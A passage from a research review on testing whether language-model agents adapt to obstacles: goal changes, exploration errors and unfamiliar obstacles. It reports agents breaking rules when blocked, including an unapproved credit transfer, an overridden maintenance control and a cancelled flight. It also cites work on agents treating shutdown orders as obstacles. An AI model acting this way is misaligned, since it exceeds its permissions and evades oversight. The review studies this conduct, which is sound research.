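If the agent cannot discover the cause, its first repair will score zero whatever its policy. Partial information lowers the maximum score. For example, an agent that can check only the free space can tell a full disk from the other two causes but cannot tell those two apart. It can learn at most 0.918 bits about the cause before its first repair, so its score should be compared with that maximum.

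The tester should calculate mutual information for the first repair the agent tries after it has had a chance to investigate, not for its final move. An agent working through a fixed sequence of repairs stops when one succeeds, so its final move can differ between runs even if it isn't adapting.

As with the distance, small samples bias the estimate upward. If the tester runs the agent only once under each of the three causes, an agent that picks among three moves at random will have an estimated mutual information of 0.96 bits on average, although the true value is zero. If each run contained a differently worded move and the tester counted each wording as a separate route, the estimate would always be the maximum of 1.585 bits.

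For larger samples and an agent that ignores the cause, the average error is roughly

(*a* − 1)(*b* − 1) / (2*N* ln 2),

where *a* is the number of causes, *b* the number of moves in use and *N* the total number of runs. With three causes and three moves, this is about 0.10 bits for 30 runs and 0.01 for 300. With 20 moves, it is still about 0.09 bits for 300 runs. Grouping moves that differ only in wording therefore makes the estimate more accurate as well as more meaningful. The tester can again estimate the error by shuffling the cause labels.

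### Errors of exploration and exploitation

A different approach is to judge whether each move was useful given what the agent knew at the time. An agent makes an exploration error when it doesn't look for new possibilities, for example if it keeps retrying the first drive in the report-saving task without looking elsewhere. It makes an exploitation error when it doesn't use what it has found, such as by ignoring the second drive after learning that it has space.

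*Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025) divides an agent's missing reward between exploration and exploitation by calculating the best return the agent could have achieved from what it had discovered. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, instead classify individual actions. Their agents move around a grid that they discover one square at a time. Some squares contain subtasks, and the agent can complete some of these only after others. The subtasks have meaningless symbols for names, so the agent can't guess the order from general knowledge.

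At each step, the researchers work out which destinations would be useful:

- If the agent has no subtask ready to complete, it should go to an unexplored square.
- If the final goal is ready, it should go there.
- If another subtask is ready, the agent may complete it or explore, as long as unexplored squares remain.

A move that brings the agent no closer to any useful destination is an error. This rule alone would miss an agent that wanders back and forth between two equally good destinations, since every step brings it closer to one of them. The researchers therefore also calculate a staleness score,

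*S* = *c* + *e* + *n*,

over the steps since the agent last made progress. Here *c* counts closed loops, *e* counts trips along the same connection beyond two, and *n* counts visits to the same square beyond two. When several useful destinations exist, a move that increases *S* is an error. An agent can walk down a corridor and back without penalty, but setting off down it again counts against it. The measure thus tolerates some repetition and penalizes it only when it becomes redundant.

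Across 13 models, lower exploration error strongly predicted success. A straight line relating success to the logarithm of exploration error explained 94.7% of the variation between models, compared with 0.6% for exploitation error. The result partly reflects the design of the maps, where an agent can't reach the goal without first finding the subtasks. Exploitation errors might matter more on a task with a known but difficult route.

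Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both succeeded in every run, but in the second half of their runs, Gemini explored more, while Claude tended to head straight for a known target. In one example, Claude avoided unexplored squares even though a path through them would have been just as short. Gemini would score higher on a measure of variety, but their success rates give no evidence that it planned better.

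### Training that narrows or widens an agent's routes

Training can reduce an agent to a few reliable routes. Ko and colleagues first trained Qwen3-1.7B to imitate successful runs, which gave it an average success rate of 66% and an ESD of 0.36 across their three environments. They then applied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favor preferred examples over rejected ones. Success rose to 68%, but ESD fell to 0.31. Comparing successes with failures does not reward the model for keeping several successful routes.

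Their own method, direct diversity optimization (DDO), returns to intermediate points in successful runs and has a larger model try other actions from there. The small model then learns to favor all the actions that led to success and to spread its choices among them more evenly. If it initially chose one successful action 90% of the time and another 10%, the training target would be 75% and 25%. DDO raised success to 76% and ESD to 0.40. Raising the DPO model's sampling temperature produced almost the same ESD, 0.39, but left success at 67%.

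To see whether wider training helped with recovery, the researchers took successful BabyAI runs, replaced one action with a different valid one, and let the model continue. The DDO model recovered in 75.2% of cases and the DPO model in 69.7%. The test used at most 120 runs per model, so this difference could easily be due to chance. Replacing an action also leaves the original route open, so an agent could often recover by undoing the change.

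Fu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents*, trained agents by reinforcement learning on simulated household tasks. One agent received extra reward for runs that visited different locations from its other attempts at the same task. When asked to put a spray bottle in a cabinet, the agent trained without this reward took the same route in seven of eight runs, while the agent trained with it split its eight runs among three routes. Both agents succeeded every time, but the entropy over routes was 0.54 bits without the extra reward and 1.41 bits with it.

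The researchers then made relevant locations unavailable in 15 tasks that had a verified alternative solution. The agent with diversity training succeeded in 85.4% of these disrupted runs, compared with 77.9% for the ordinary agent. It had done slightly worse on the undisturbed tasks, succeeding in 97.5% compared with 99.2%. This is fair evidence that practicing several routes makes an agent more robust, although it comes from one training run per method. It is weaker evidence of replanning, because an agent that has learned three routes can switch to another without working out anything new.

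### Efficient planners can score low on variety

A planner that understands an obstacle may need only one well-chosen alternative, so low variety alone does not show that an agent is rigid. If the first disk is full and the second drive is suitable, an agent that goes straight to the second drive in every run has zero entropy and the lowest possible ESD for an agent that always succeeds.

The evidence supports this objection. The ordinary agent in the household study usually followed one route to the cabinet, and it varied its locations less across the wider set of tasks. It still completed 77.9% of the disrupted tasks, so the variety an agent shows in unblocked tasks can understate what it can do when blocked. In *EconEvals* (2025), which tested language models on purchasing and scheduling decisions, how much a model explored was not consistently related to its score. *IntentNav* (2026),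 a study of robots searching for objects, notes that covering more of the space isn't always better if the robot finds its target early.

Low variety counts against an agent when its chosen route isn't working. In *Failing to Explore* (2026), models searching for the highest point on a hidden landscape often settled on a minor peak early and spent most of their remaining attempts nearby. Simple programmed strategies that explored first did better.

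Mutual information partly answers the objection because it increases when repairs differ between causes, not when they vary within one cause. An efficient planner gets the maximum score if it uses a different repair for each cause and always uses the same repair for a given cause. This works only if no single repair overcomes every obstacle, as in a sound obstacle swap.

The tester can also block each route after the agent uses it. If the agent saves to the second drive, the tester removes access to that drive in the next run, and in the run after that also blocks whatever the agent chose instead. An efficient planner may use the same route every time until it is blocked, then find several others. An agent with only one fallback will fail as soon as that fallback is blocked, even though its original runs looked the same as the planner's.

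## Changing the goal while the block stays the same

An agent can choose a suitable repair for each obstacle and still ignore its goal. To detect this, the tester keeps the block the same and changes the goal. For example, switching to a second drive is a sensible repair when the first is full, but it serves no purpose if the user has just written that nobody needs the report anymore. An agent with a cue-triggered repertoire would switch anyway, because the full drive is its cue.

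### Three ways to change the goal

In each version, the first drive is full and the first write returns "write failed".

- The goal is already met. A colleague has put the same report on the second drive, and the agent can find it by listing the files there.
- The goal loses its value after the block appears. Once the write has failed, the user says that the team no longer needs the report.
- The goal is a different one. A program has to read the report from the first drive overnight, so the second drive is no use and the agent has to free space on the first.

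| Policy | Report already on the second drive | Report no longer needed | Report must be on the first drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the same call | Keeps writing to the first drive | Keeps writing to the first drive | Keeps writing to the first drive |
| Fixed fallback sequence | Ends by saving another copy to the second drive | Ends by saving to the second drive | Ends by saving to the second drive |
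| Cue-triggered repertoire | Checks, then saves another copy to the second drive | Checks, then saves to the second drive | Checks, then saves to the second drive |
| Adaptive replanning | Tells the user that the team already has the report | Stops | Checks, then frees space on the first drive |

An agent with a larger repertoire of stereotyped responses could pass some of these tests. For example, it may have learned to halt whenever it reads a familiar cue like "We no longer need it." The third test is harder to pass this way because the agent has to keep working and choose a repair that leads to the new end state.

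An agent that carries on after its task is withdrawn may still be pursuing the old goal rather than following a stereotyped routine. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) describes an agent that treats a changed instruction or a shutdown order as another obstacle to overcome. To test for this, the tester can check whether the agent invents new workarounds to finish the withdrawn task or merely completes the repair it had started.

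### Devaluation experiments on rats

Psychologists developed the second test to find out whether rats press a lever to get the food it delivers. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food and gave them another type whether or not they pressed. They then gave one group an aversion to the food from the lever and a control group an aversion to the other food. In a later test in which the lever delivered nothing, the first group pressed it less than the control group did.

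Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) recount in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* that the lever had delivered sucrose pellets and that injections of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill, produced the aversion. Both groups had developed an aversion to a food, so illness alone cannot explain the difference. The lever delivered nothing during the test so that the rats could not learn then that pressing it led to something unpleasant. They had to combine their existing knowledge that pressing produced this food with their knowledge that they no longer wanted it.

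Both precautions also apply to AI agents. As a control, the tester can tell the agent after the failed write that the team no longer needs a different report. An agent that halts after any interruption will halt here too. The tester should also score the agent's first action after the message, before the agent can learn from a tool result that the repair is pointless.

Dickinson and Balleine later defined goal-directed action by two criteria, and Balleine and Dezfouli (2019), in *Hierarchical Action Control*, require an action to meet both. The action must change when its causal relation to the outcome changes, and also when the value of the outcome changes. Swapping the obstacle tests something like the first criterion, since it alters what each repair will achieve, and withdrawing the goal tests the second.

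Rescorla's experiments, as described by Balleine and colleagues, also provide a precedent for comparing two goals. Rats pressed a lever for one food and pulled a chain for another. After Rescorla paired one food with illness, the rats cut back on the action that had produced it.

The rat experiments also show that a change in a goal's value may affect some steps of a plan before others. Balleine and colleagues trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in sequence, a lever press and a chain pull, for a sucrose drink. After a single pairing of the drink with illness, the rats performed the second action less but the first as often as before. They cut back on the first only if they had tasted the drink again after the illness. An agent might similarly delete files to make room for a report and then not save the report, so the tester should score the preparatory steps separately.

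The amount of training also matters in some experiments. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* describes Adams's finding, since replicated, that rats respond to devaluation after moderate training but not after extensive training. But *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* notes that in many studies, actions stayed sensitive to devaluation even after extensive training. Balleine and Dezfouli add that insensitivity doesn't prove habit, because an animal may be confused or forgetful, or may fail to connect what it knows with what it wants. Similarly, an AI agent that doesn't respond to a changed goal may have overlooked a message in a long conversation.

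### What language-model agents do when the goal changes

No published study of language-model agents appears to withdraw an agent's whole goal after a block, or to place the same block in front of two goals that need different detours. The closest studies change the goal, or the usefulness of a step toward it, when nothing is blocking the agent.

The best evidence concerns goals that are already met. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, gave coding agents 200 real bug reports after applying the correct fix to the code. The agents could add tests or documentation, but any other edit counted as a failure. Across five models, they made needless edits in 35% to 65% of cases. The instructions had a large effect on how often two of the models correctly left the code alone:

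| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| The bug report only | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to address the report | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or report that it is gone | 80.5% | 88.5% |

Failure to notice the fix explains only some of the needless edits. Another model judged that Sonnet had recognized the fix in 79.5% of runs with the third instruction and 81.0% with the fourth, yet Sonnet refrained from editing much more often when the instruction named "no change" as an acceptable result. Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that the edits depend on what the agent counts as success. An agent that edits working code may therefore be ignoring its goal or pursuing a different one, such as producing a patch. A tester can reduce this ambiguity by stating the desired end state instead of the work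 to be done.

Leaving the code alone is also weak evidence that an agent has checked its goal. Gloaguen and colleagues ran 150 tasks in which a weaker model had applied a faulty fix, so the bug remained. Given only the bug report, Sonnet made no meaningful edit in 70.7% of these tasks and GPT-5.4 mini in 77.3%. With the fourth instruction, the figures rose to 81.3% and 93.6%. Both models left the code alone at least as often when the bug remained as when it was gone. However, these bugs were harder than average, and the models fixed only about a quarter of them when they started from the original code, so they may have been unable to spot what was still wrong.

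In a maze experiment by Arghal and colleagues, an agent sometimes fetched a key that no door required. This resembles devaluation because a familiar step had lost its use. The agent also strayed toward the key without picking it up. In the mazes without a door, 75% of its suboptimal moves were toward the key. In another maze, which had two equally short paths, the agent collected a useless key from one of them in 67.3% of runs. However, the key was useless from the start, so the agent never had to abandon a plan already begun.

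In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) changed the user's request partway through 165 web tasks. The user added a requirement, corrected a mistake or dropped a detail, but never withdrew the whole task. When the user corrected a mistake, Claude Opus 4.5 met the revised goal in over half the runs within about 15 further actions. It almost never did so without the correction, so it was using the new information. In one failed run, an agent comparing travel times received a new starting point but left the old one in the route planner and reported times for the wrong journey.

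An agent may also mix its old and new goals. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), agents managed a simulated stock portfolio and had to switch goals, for example between raising profits and cutting emissions. When goal switching was the only pressure, agents that later misstated their goal nearly always described a hybrid of the two. In the report-saving task, an agent with a hybrid goal might free space on the first drive and also save a copy to the second, which a pass-or-fail score would not show.

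### Separating weak ability from weak pursuit

An agent that doesn't adapt to a new goal may be unable to carry out the detour that the goal requires. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, address this by comparing what a model achieves with what its measured abilities would allow. Their score is

GD = (*R*(actual) − *R*(random)) / (*R*(full use) − *R*(random)),

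where *R* is the average result on the task. *R*(random) is the result of choosing actions at random, and *R*(full use) is the predicted result if the model applied its abilities fully. A score of 1 means that the model did as well as its abilities allow, even if it did badly, and a score of 0 means that it did no better than chance.

In an invented example, the report must be saved on the first drive, and random repairs achieve this in 10% of runs. When the tester asks the agent only to free space, it succeeds in 80% of runs, and the write always works after that, so full use of its abilities would give 80%. If the agent saves the report correctly in 45% of runs, its score is (0.45 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10) = 0.5, meaning it achieves half of the improvement over chance that its abilities allow.

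Everitt and colleagues tested eight models, all since replaced by newer ones, on stacking simulated blocks. In one task, the model had to build the tallest two-block tower it could. It could measure each block any number of times, but the measurements were noisy. The researchers first recorded how accurately the model estimated a block's height when that was its only task. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and always chose the two blocks with the greatest estimated heights. The average height of the simulated builder's towers served as *R*(full use).

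Most models fell short of using their full abilities on at least some tasks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for instance, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure more, then built a poor tower without doing so. A prompt urging Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance, but it remained well below the predicted level.

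The score can also distinguish pursuing a goal from achieving it. On a task that combined planning and building, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash made mistakes but still scored very high because they did about as well as their abilities predicted. GPT-4o could build a specified tower almost perfectly but did no better than the others on the combined task, so its score was lower.

In another test, the model had to build a 15-block tower that collapsed at a preset height, and could then rebuild or give up. Models with higher scores were generally more willing to rebuild, except for the Gemini models. This measures persistence rather than replanning, since rebuilding the tower in the same way is a retry.

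The method assumes that a model makes a full effort on the short subtasks and understands how they fit together. It also measures only how well the model pursues the goal in the prompt. For example, a model trained to keep its answers short may take fewer measurements because it is trading accuracy for brevity. A goal-change test would need a separate score for each goal. A high score for the original goal and a low one for the new goal would suggest that the agent failed to switch, since the calculation already accounts for differences in ability.

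### When the official route is closed

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tested whether agents break rules to complete a task. They built seven workplace tasks, such as keeping a cloud service from running out of credits. Each has an official procedure and a shortcut, which the rules usually forbid. Ten models attempted every task under eight conditions, three times each, for 1,680 runs. Four of the conditions are the most relevant here:

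| Official route | Shortcut | Runs in which the agent took the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Forbidden but useful | 4 of 210 |
| Blocked | Forbidden but useful | 37 of 210 |
| Open | Permitted and useful | 17 of 210 |
| Open | Permitted but useless | 1 of 210 |

Blocking the official route raised the rate of shortcuts from 1.9% to 17.6%. An agent choosing means to an end and an agent following a fixed sequence of "official route, then shortcut" could both produce this increase, because the second agent would take the shortcut only when the official route failed. In 74 of the 83 shortcut runs that a later audit confirmed, the agent had tried the official route first, which is consistent with a fixed sequence.

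The drop from 17 to 1 is better evidence that agents chose the shortcut for its effect. The two conditions were meant to differ only in how useful the shortcut was. The official route was open and the shortcut was permitted in both, so neither early success nor the rules can explain the drop.

Across all eight conditions, Gemini 3 Flash took the shortcut in 17.3% of runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7%. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took it, and none of the other six models exceeded 6.5%. Telling agents that the task was critical did not change the rate. This is weak evidence of whether they cared about the outcome, because the official route was open in that comparison and higher stakes gave them no reason to leave it.

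In one pair of runs, two models responded differently to the same block. A team's cloud service was 900 credits short and would slow down in six hours. Both agents reduced the team's own services, which cut the shortfall to 500, and requested an extension, which would take 72 hours to process. A tool could move credits from another team, but policy required the finance department's approval. GPT-5.5 reported the remaining shortfall and did not transfer any credits. GLM-5.1 transferred 500 credits and wrote that Finance could reconcile the accounts later.

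### Stopping can serve the goal

The benchmark records GPT-5.5's run as incomplete and GLM-5.1's as complete. If the goal is only to keep the service running, GLM-5.1 pursued it more effectively. But if the agent must also stay within the team's authority, the transfer defeats part of the goal, and stopping with a clear report is the best action left. In the unsolvable tasks in *Hell or High Water* and BENCH2ROBUST, nothing the agent can do will work, whereas here the transfer would work but the agent doesn't have permission to make it.

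Stopping can also be a stereotyped response, as when a model gives up after any error. *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026) sets a useful standard by counting a stop as correct only if the agent has identified the true, unavoidable reason for stopping and has no permitted action left. GPT-5.5's run comes close to meeting this standard because the agent took the permitted steps first and named the missing approval.

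A stronger test would keep the official route blocked but grant the approval. An agent that stopped because of the rule should now make the transfer, while one that stops whenever it meets a block should stop again. *Instrumental Choices* has no such condition, because the official route is open whenever the shortcut is permitted. So we can't tell from GPT-5.5's perfect record whether it was responding to permission or avoiding the shortcut regardless.

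In a small follow-up, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues changed what counted as success while leaving the block in place. They reran three blocked tasks with the two Gemini models, which took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. When the agents could complete the task by trying the official route and then reporting the block, shortcuts fell to 4 of 18 runs, and the other 14 ended with an accepted report. Agents seeking whatever counted as completion would behave this way. However, simply reminding the agents to report blocks rather than break policy also reduced shortcuts to 4 of 18 runs, so the new success condition may have worked only as a reminder. One agent filed the report after overriding a maintenance control and finishing the job.

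A fair test of restraint also has to check that the agent acts when it should. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of tasks that differ in one detail of the instruction, environment or tools. The agent should act in one version and refuse or ask for clarification in the other. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pairs right. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% right, and 13 models stayed below 50%. How well a model held back was largely independent of how well it completed tasks.

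The timing of a stop also matters. Liu, Zhang and colleagues found agents that canceled a flight and then discovered that no suitable replacement existed. The agents correctly reported that they could not finish, but the traveler had already lost the original seat. An agent trying to get the traveler to the destination would have checked for a replacement before canceling.

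## Building obstacles that training is unlikely to have covered

Changing the cause, the message, the tools or the goal can expose a fixed fallback sequence, but an agent with enough learned responses to specific cues could pass most of those tests. Language models could have learned many such responses from manuals and help forums, which discuss timeouts, missing packages and denied permissions at length, usually alongside the standard fix. An agent that gets past one of these errors may therefore have recalled the fix. A stricter test needs obstacles whose fixes the agent is unlikely to have seen.

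### Obstacles in ordinary work

Agents meet plenty of obstacles in ordinary work, but many are familiar to them. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) studied CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents rerun the code behind published research. In a separate experiment, five people reproduced results from 20 other papers, sometimes alone and sometimes with an agent running GPT-5.4. The logs of the 25 runs with an agent contained 122 blockers, of which 74 arose during setup, 40 while the code was running and 8 while the agent was extracting or reporting results.

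In a comparison with people working alone, the agent at least partly resolved all but 2 of 114 blockers, while the people left 11 of 60 unresolved. But many of the agent's repairs were standard. It installed a slightly older version of a language-processing package that failed to load, and it moved to an older release of the programming language R when another paper's code kept failing. The log count also includes many brief interruptions. The people who worked with the agent reported only 30 substantial blockers, 10 of which needed human help.

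One case from the benchmark shows how hard it is to tell recall from diagnosis. A program crashed because its directory path was too long for a type of connection that its parallel worker processes used. Several agents traced the crash to the path length and turned off the worker processes. But in one run, Claude Opus 4.6 turned them off before anything crashed. It may have foreseen the problem, or it may have learned that this setting often causes trouble.

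### Five ways to make an obstacle unfamiliar

The methods in this table run roughly from weakest to strongest:

| Method | Explanation it rules out | What could still explain a success |
|---|---|---|
| Rename the tools and errors | Matching familiar words | Recognizing a familiar problem under new names |
| Generate environments by program | Recalling this particular task and its answer | A learned method for tasks of this type |
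| Change a rule so that the standard fix fails | Applying the standard fix automatically | Another fix from the repertoire |
| Combine familiar obstacles in a new way | Recalling a complete solution | Learned responses applied one after another |
| Invent a cause with a discoverable remedy | A learned fix for this cause | General habits of investigation, or an analogy with a familiar system |

### New names and layouts

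A tester might rename an obstacle by replacing "write failed" with a made-up code and giving the tools meaningless names. An agent that relied on familiar wording would then do worse, but a capable model may recognize the original problem. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) tested models on tic-tac-toe, keeping the underlying game the same but changing its description. In one version, players claim numbers, and three numbers that add up to 30 can win. The models played about as well as in the original game, but their written reasoning showed that they often recognized tic-tac-toe, so they may still have used memorized strategies.

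Renaming can also make a task harder for reasons unrelated to memory. In *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), changing a game's layout or characters could slow an agent's learning even when the rules stayed the same.

Arghal and colleagues generated 300 grid mazes of various sizes and wall densities and compared GPT-OSS-20B's moves with optimal ones. They then reflected, rotated or transposed each maze, or swapped its start and goal, which preserved difficulty by keeping the size, wall density and shortest path length the same. None of the performance measures changed significantly, so the agent doesn't seem to have relied on particular layouts or favored certain directions. However, a general learned method for solving mazes would produce the same result, because the rules of movement never changed. The agent could also see the whole maze, so it never had to discover what was blocking it.

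The share of the agent's moves that were optimal fell from 97.3% in the smallest mazes to 78.7% in the largest. To see whether the agent was pursuing the goal less well or misreading the maze, the researchers trained a classifier to reconstruct the model's picture of the maze from its internal activity. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right in the reconstructed one. This suggests that many errors came from an inaccurate picture of the maze, although some moves would match by chance because there were only four to choose from.

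Renaming objects might also help show why the agent sometimes fetched a useless key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, the agent should fetch the key less often when the key has a meaningless name.

### Environments generated by program

A program can build each task from random choices, as with the generated functions in *Hell or High Water*, so the agent is unlikely to have seen that exact task before. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) uses random grids to test how agents adapt to changing conditions. The agent has to collect three keys and leave through a door, but it can see only nearby squares. It can also activate "rule tiles", which turn into a key, a hazard or an empty square depending on its energy and surroundings, a rule it isn't told. Conditions such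 as the reliability of movement can shift every 25 steps, the game moves the agent to another square every 50 steps, and the agent's actions become less reliable or more costly after 100 steps.

Each model played 50 games on each size of grid:

| Model | Games won, 6×6 | Games won, 8×8 | Games won, 10×10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48% | 40% | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% | 28% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48% | 42% | 32% |
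| GPT-5 mini | 34% | 22% | 30% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 0% | 0% |

The four stronger models did most of their scanning and measuring in the first few steps, even though conditions kept changing. This pattern is consistent with agents forming a view of the world early and seldom rechecking it.

The low success rates are weaker evidence of poor adaptation. By default, the map starts with only two of the three keys, and a rule tile produces a key at most half the time, so even a perfect player would probably lose some games. The four stronger models also won in 23 to 85 steps on average, so many of those games ended before the change at step 100. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka varied one condition at a time but ran only five games per setting, too few to reliably separate real effects from luck.

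### Rules that defeat the standard fix

Experience can make a problem harder to solve. In functional fixedness, a person fails to see a new use for something familiar, and in mental set, a person sticks to a familiar method. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) traces these ideas to Duncker (1945) and Luchins (1942). A tester can look for similar errors in language models by changing a detail of a familiar-looking problem so that the usual answer is wrong.

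In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) removed the trick from 30 popular riddles. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is the name of his horse. In the altered version, he leaves on Monday. Nine models answered 84.9% of the original riddles correctly but 50.7% of the altered ones. The altered riddles were not harder in themselves, since 100 human participants answered 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered ones correctly.

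The researchers also asked each model to continue each original riddle from its first 40%. Models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. This is strong evidence that recall helped with the originals and interfered with the altered versions. But the models ran without extended reasoning, so the result may not carry over to agents that reason at length before acting. Gemini 3.1 Pro also switched to literal reasoning on most of the altered riddles.

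Some failures on altered problems come from not noticing the change. In *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025), models generally did better on subtly altered school problems when they could also see the original problem or examples of other altered ones. *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?* (2025) studies mental set more directly but is less informative. Worked examples made three older models more accurate but did not change the number of steps they took. The paper interprets the models' need for several steps as a sign of mental set, but a model can reason in many steps without being stuck on one method. For an agent, a better test would present several blocks that the same repair fixes, then one that looks similar but needs a different repair.

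*When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of altered rules to agents that work at a command line. The researchers' software analyzes successful runs of a task, finds an assumption the agent made, and changes the task so that the assumption is false. For example, an agent may save its output in a directory it assumes is writable. In the changed task, the directory is read-only, and the agent has to restore access or find another way to finish. The instructions and grading stay the same. The researchers keep a changed task only if the original solution fails, an adapted solution works, and GPT-5.5 solves it at least once in eight attempts.

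All seven models did worse on the changed tasks. These are the results for four of them on the largest of three task sets:

| Model | Original tasks | Changed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 94.5% | 61.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% |

Telling the agents what had changed, but not what to do about it, recovered an average of 71.7% of the lost performance. Most of the loss therefore came from having to discover the change while working. This took more than noticing that something was wrong. According to a GPT-5.5 judge, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 both recognized the change in about 80% of runs, but GPT-5.5 revised its strategy in 77.5% and Grok in 47.1%.

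Success on these tasks is good evidence that an agent isn't automatically reusing the original solution. It is weaker evidence that the agent isn't drawing on a repertoire of learned fixes, because a read-only directory is a common problem with well-known fixes. Singh and colleagues also chose their test sets partly by how plausible the changes would be in real use, which favors problems that software users have already met and written about.

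### Familiar pieces in new combinations

A tester can also combine obstacles that are familiar individually but seldom occur together. In the report-saving task, for example, the first drive could be full while the program that frees space needs a temporary file on that same drive. The agent may know a fix for each problem, but it has to see that one gets in the way of the other. If each fix simply revealed the next familiar error, the agent could get through by recalling one response at a time. (Whether a new combination of learned moves counts as replanning is a separate question.)

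*BuilderBench* (Ghugare, Creus Castanyer et al., 2025) uses combinations of this kind in a simulation where a robot arm builds structures from blocks. The physics is ordinary, and the agent can pick up, rotate and place blocks. Easy tasks need only a series of placements, while hard ones may require temporary supports or counterweights. The researchers tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, all since replaced by newer models. Agents that could make three attempts and keep notes solved over 90% of the easy tasks on average. On the 27 hard tasks, nearly every agent scored zero, and the best solved two.

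One hard task is to build a T from three cubes, with two side by side on top of one. Each cube is 4 cm wide, so the center of each upper cube is 2 cm from the middle of the base, exactly at the base's edge, and an upper cube easily falls off. If the agent turns the base by 45°, its corners reach 4/√2 ≈ 2.8 cm from the middle, and both upper cubes have enough support.

Claude Opus 4.6 tried the same direct placement three times in its first attempt, and the cube fell each time. By its third attempt, it had concluded that it could get at most two of the three cubes into position. In its notes, it mentioned "angling" as a possible creative solution but called it unlikely, and it never tried turning the base.

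Ghugare, Narasimhan and Eysenbach describe similar failures in *AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction*. In one task, the agent had to get two cubes into position in mid-air. It guessed that an invisible base would hold them, although its first attempt had already shown that cubes fell to the ground there. The solution was to stack the cubes and lift both at once. In another task, the agent decided that one way of gripping the cubes was inaccurate and never checked. The researchers conclude that the agents kept choosing whatever seemed likely to succeed immediately, instead of running small experiments to learn more.

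These transcripts are good evidence of failed exploration, but the scores don't show that unfamiliarity was the cause. The hard tasks also need more planning and finer control than the easy ones, and each agent had only one run per task. Describing the scene in coordinates may make the physics harder for a language model to follow, although the agents solved some easy tasks with up to nine cubes. Telling the agent to turn the base would show whether it could carry out the solution, just as naming the detour would when a tool is disabled.

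### A file store with an invented rule

The strongest method is to invent a cause for the obstacle that no real system is known to have and give the agent a fair way to discover the remedy. The example below applies this method to the report-saving task and includes a familiar version that takes the same steps.

A program will read the report from the team's folder, so the agent has to save it there. The report is 40 kilobytes (KB), and the folder contains files of 4, 6, 8, 12 and 60 KB. In both versions, the first write returns "write refused", and no tool reports the free space.

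- In the familiar version, the folder is full. The agent can make room by moving the 60 KB file to an archive. Moving all four smaller files would free only 30 KB.
- In the invented version, there is plenty of space, but the folder accepts a new file only if the last file anyone opened there was larger. The agent can open the 60 KB file and then write the report. Repeating the write, changing the file name, changing permissions and freeing space all fail.

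The clue is a log of earlier attempts to save a 30 KB file:

| Action just before the write | Result in the familiar version | Result in the invented version |
|---|---|---|
| Moved a 50 KB file out of the folder | Saved | Refused |
| Moved a 10 KB file out of the folder | Refused | Refused |
| Opened a 50 KB file | Refused | Saved |
| Opened a 10 KB file | Refused | Refused |

In both versions, the agent can succeed by reading the log, listing the files, acting on the 60 KB file and writing the report. The logs contain the same amount of information, and the agent has to compare file sizes in both. The main difference is that making room is a standard fix, while opening a large file is not.

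An agent might solve the invented version by accident if it opened the 60 KB file while looking around. To check for this, the tester can ask the agent to save another report in a second folder with the same rule but different file sizes. An agent that has learned the rule will open a large enough file before its first write. The test could also continue over several rounds, as in *OpenSocialJax* (2026), where a hidden rule stays the same for five trials and agents carry their evidence and notes from one trial to the next.

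### Separating unfamiliarity from difficulty

Suppose an agent solves the invented version in 45% of runs. It may depend on familiar fixes, or it may have trouble reading logs and comparing sizes. If it solves the familiar version in 90% of runs, the second explanation is unlikely. If it solves both in about 45%, unfamiliarity made little difference. Stating the invented rule in the instructions would show whether the agent can carry out the remedy once it knows the rule.

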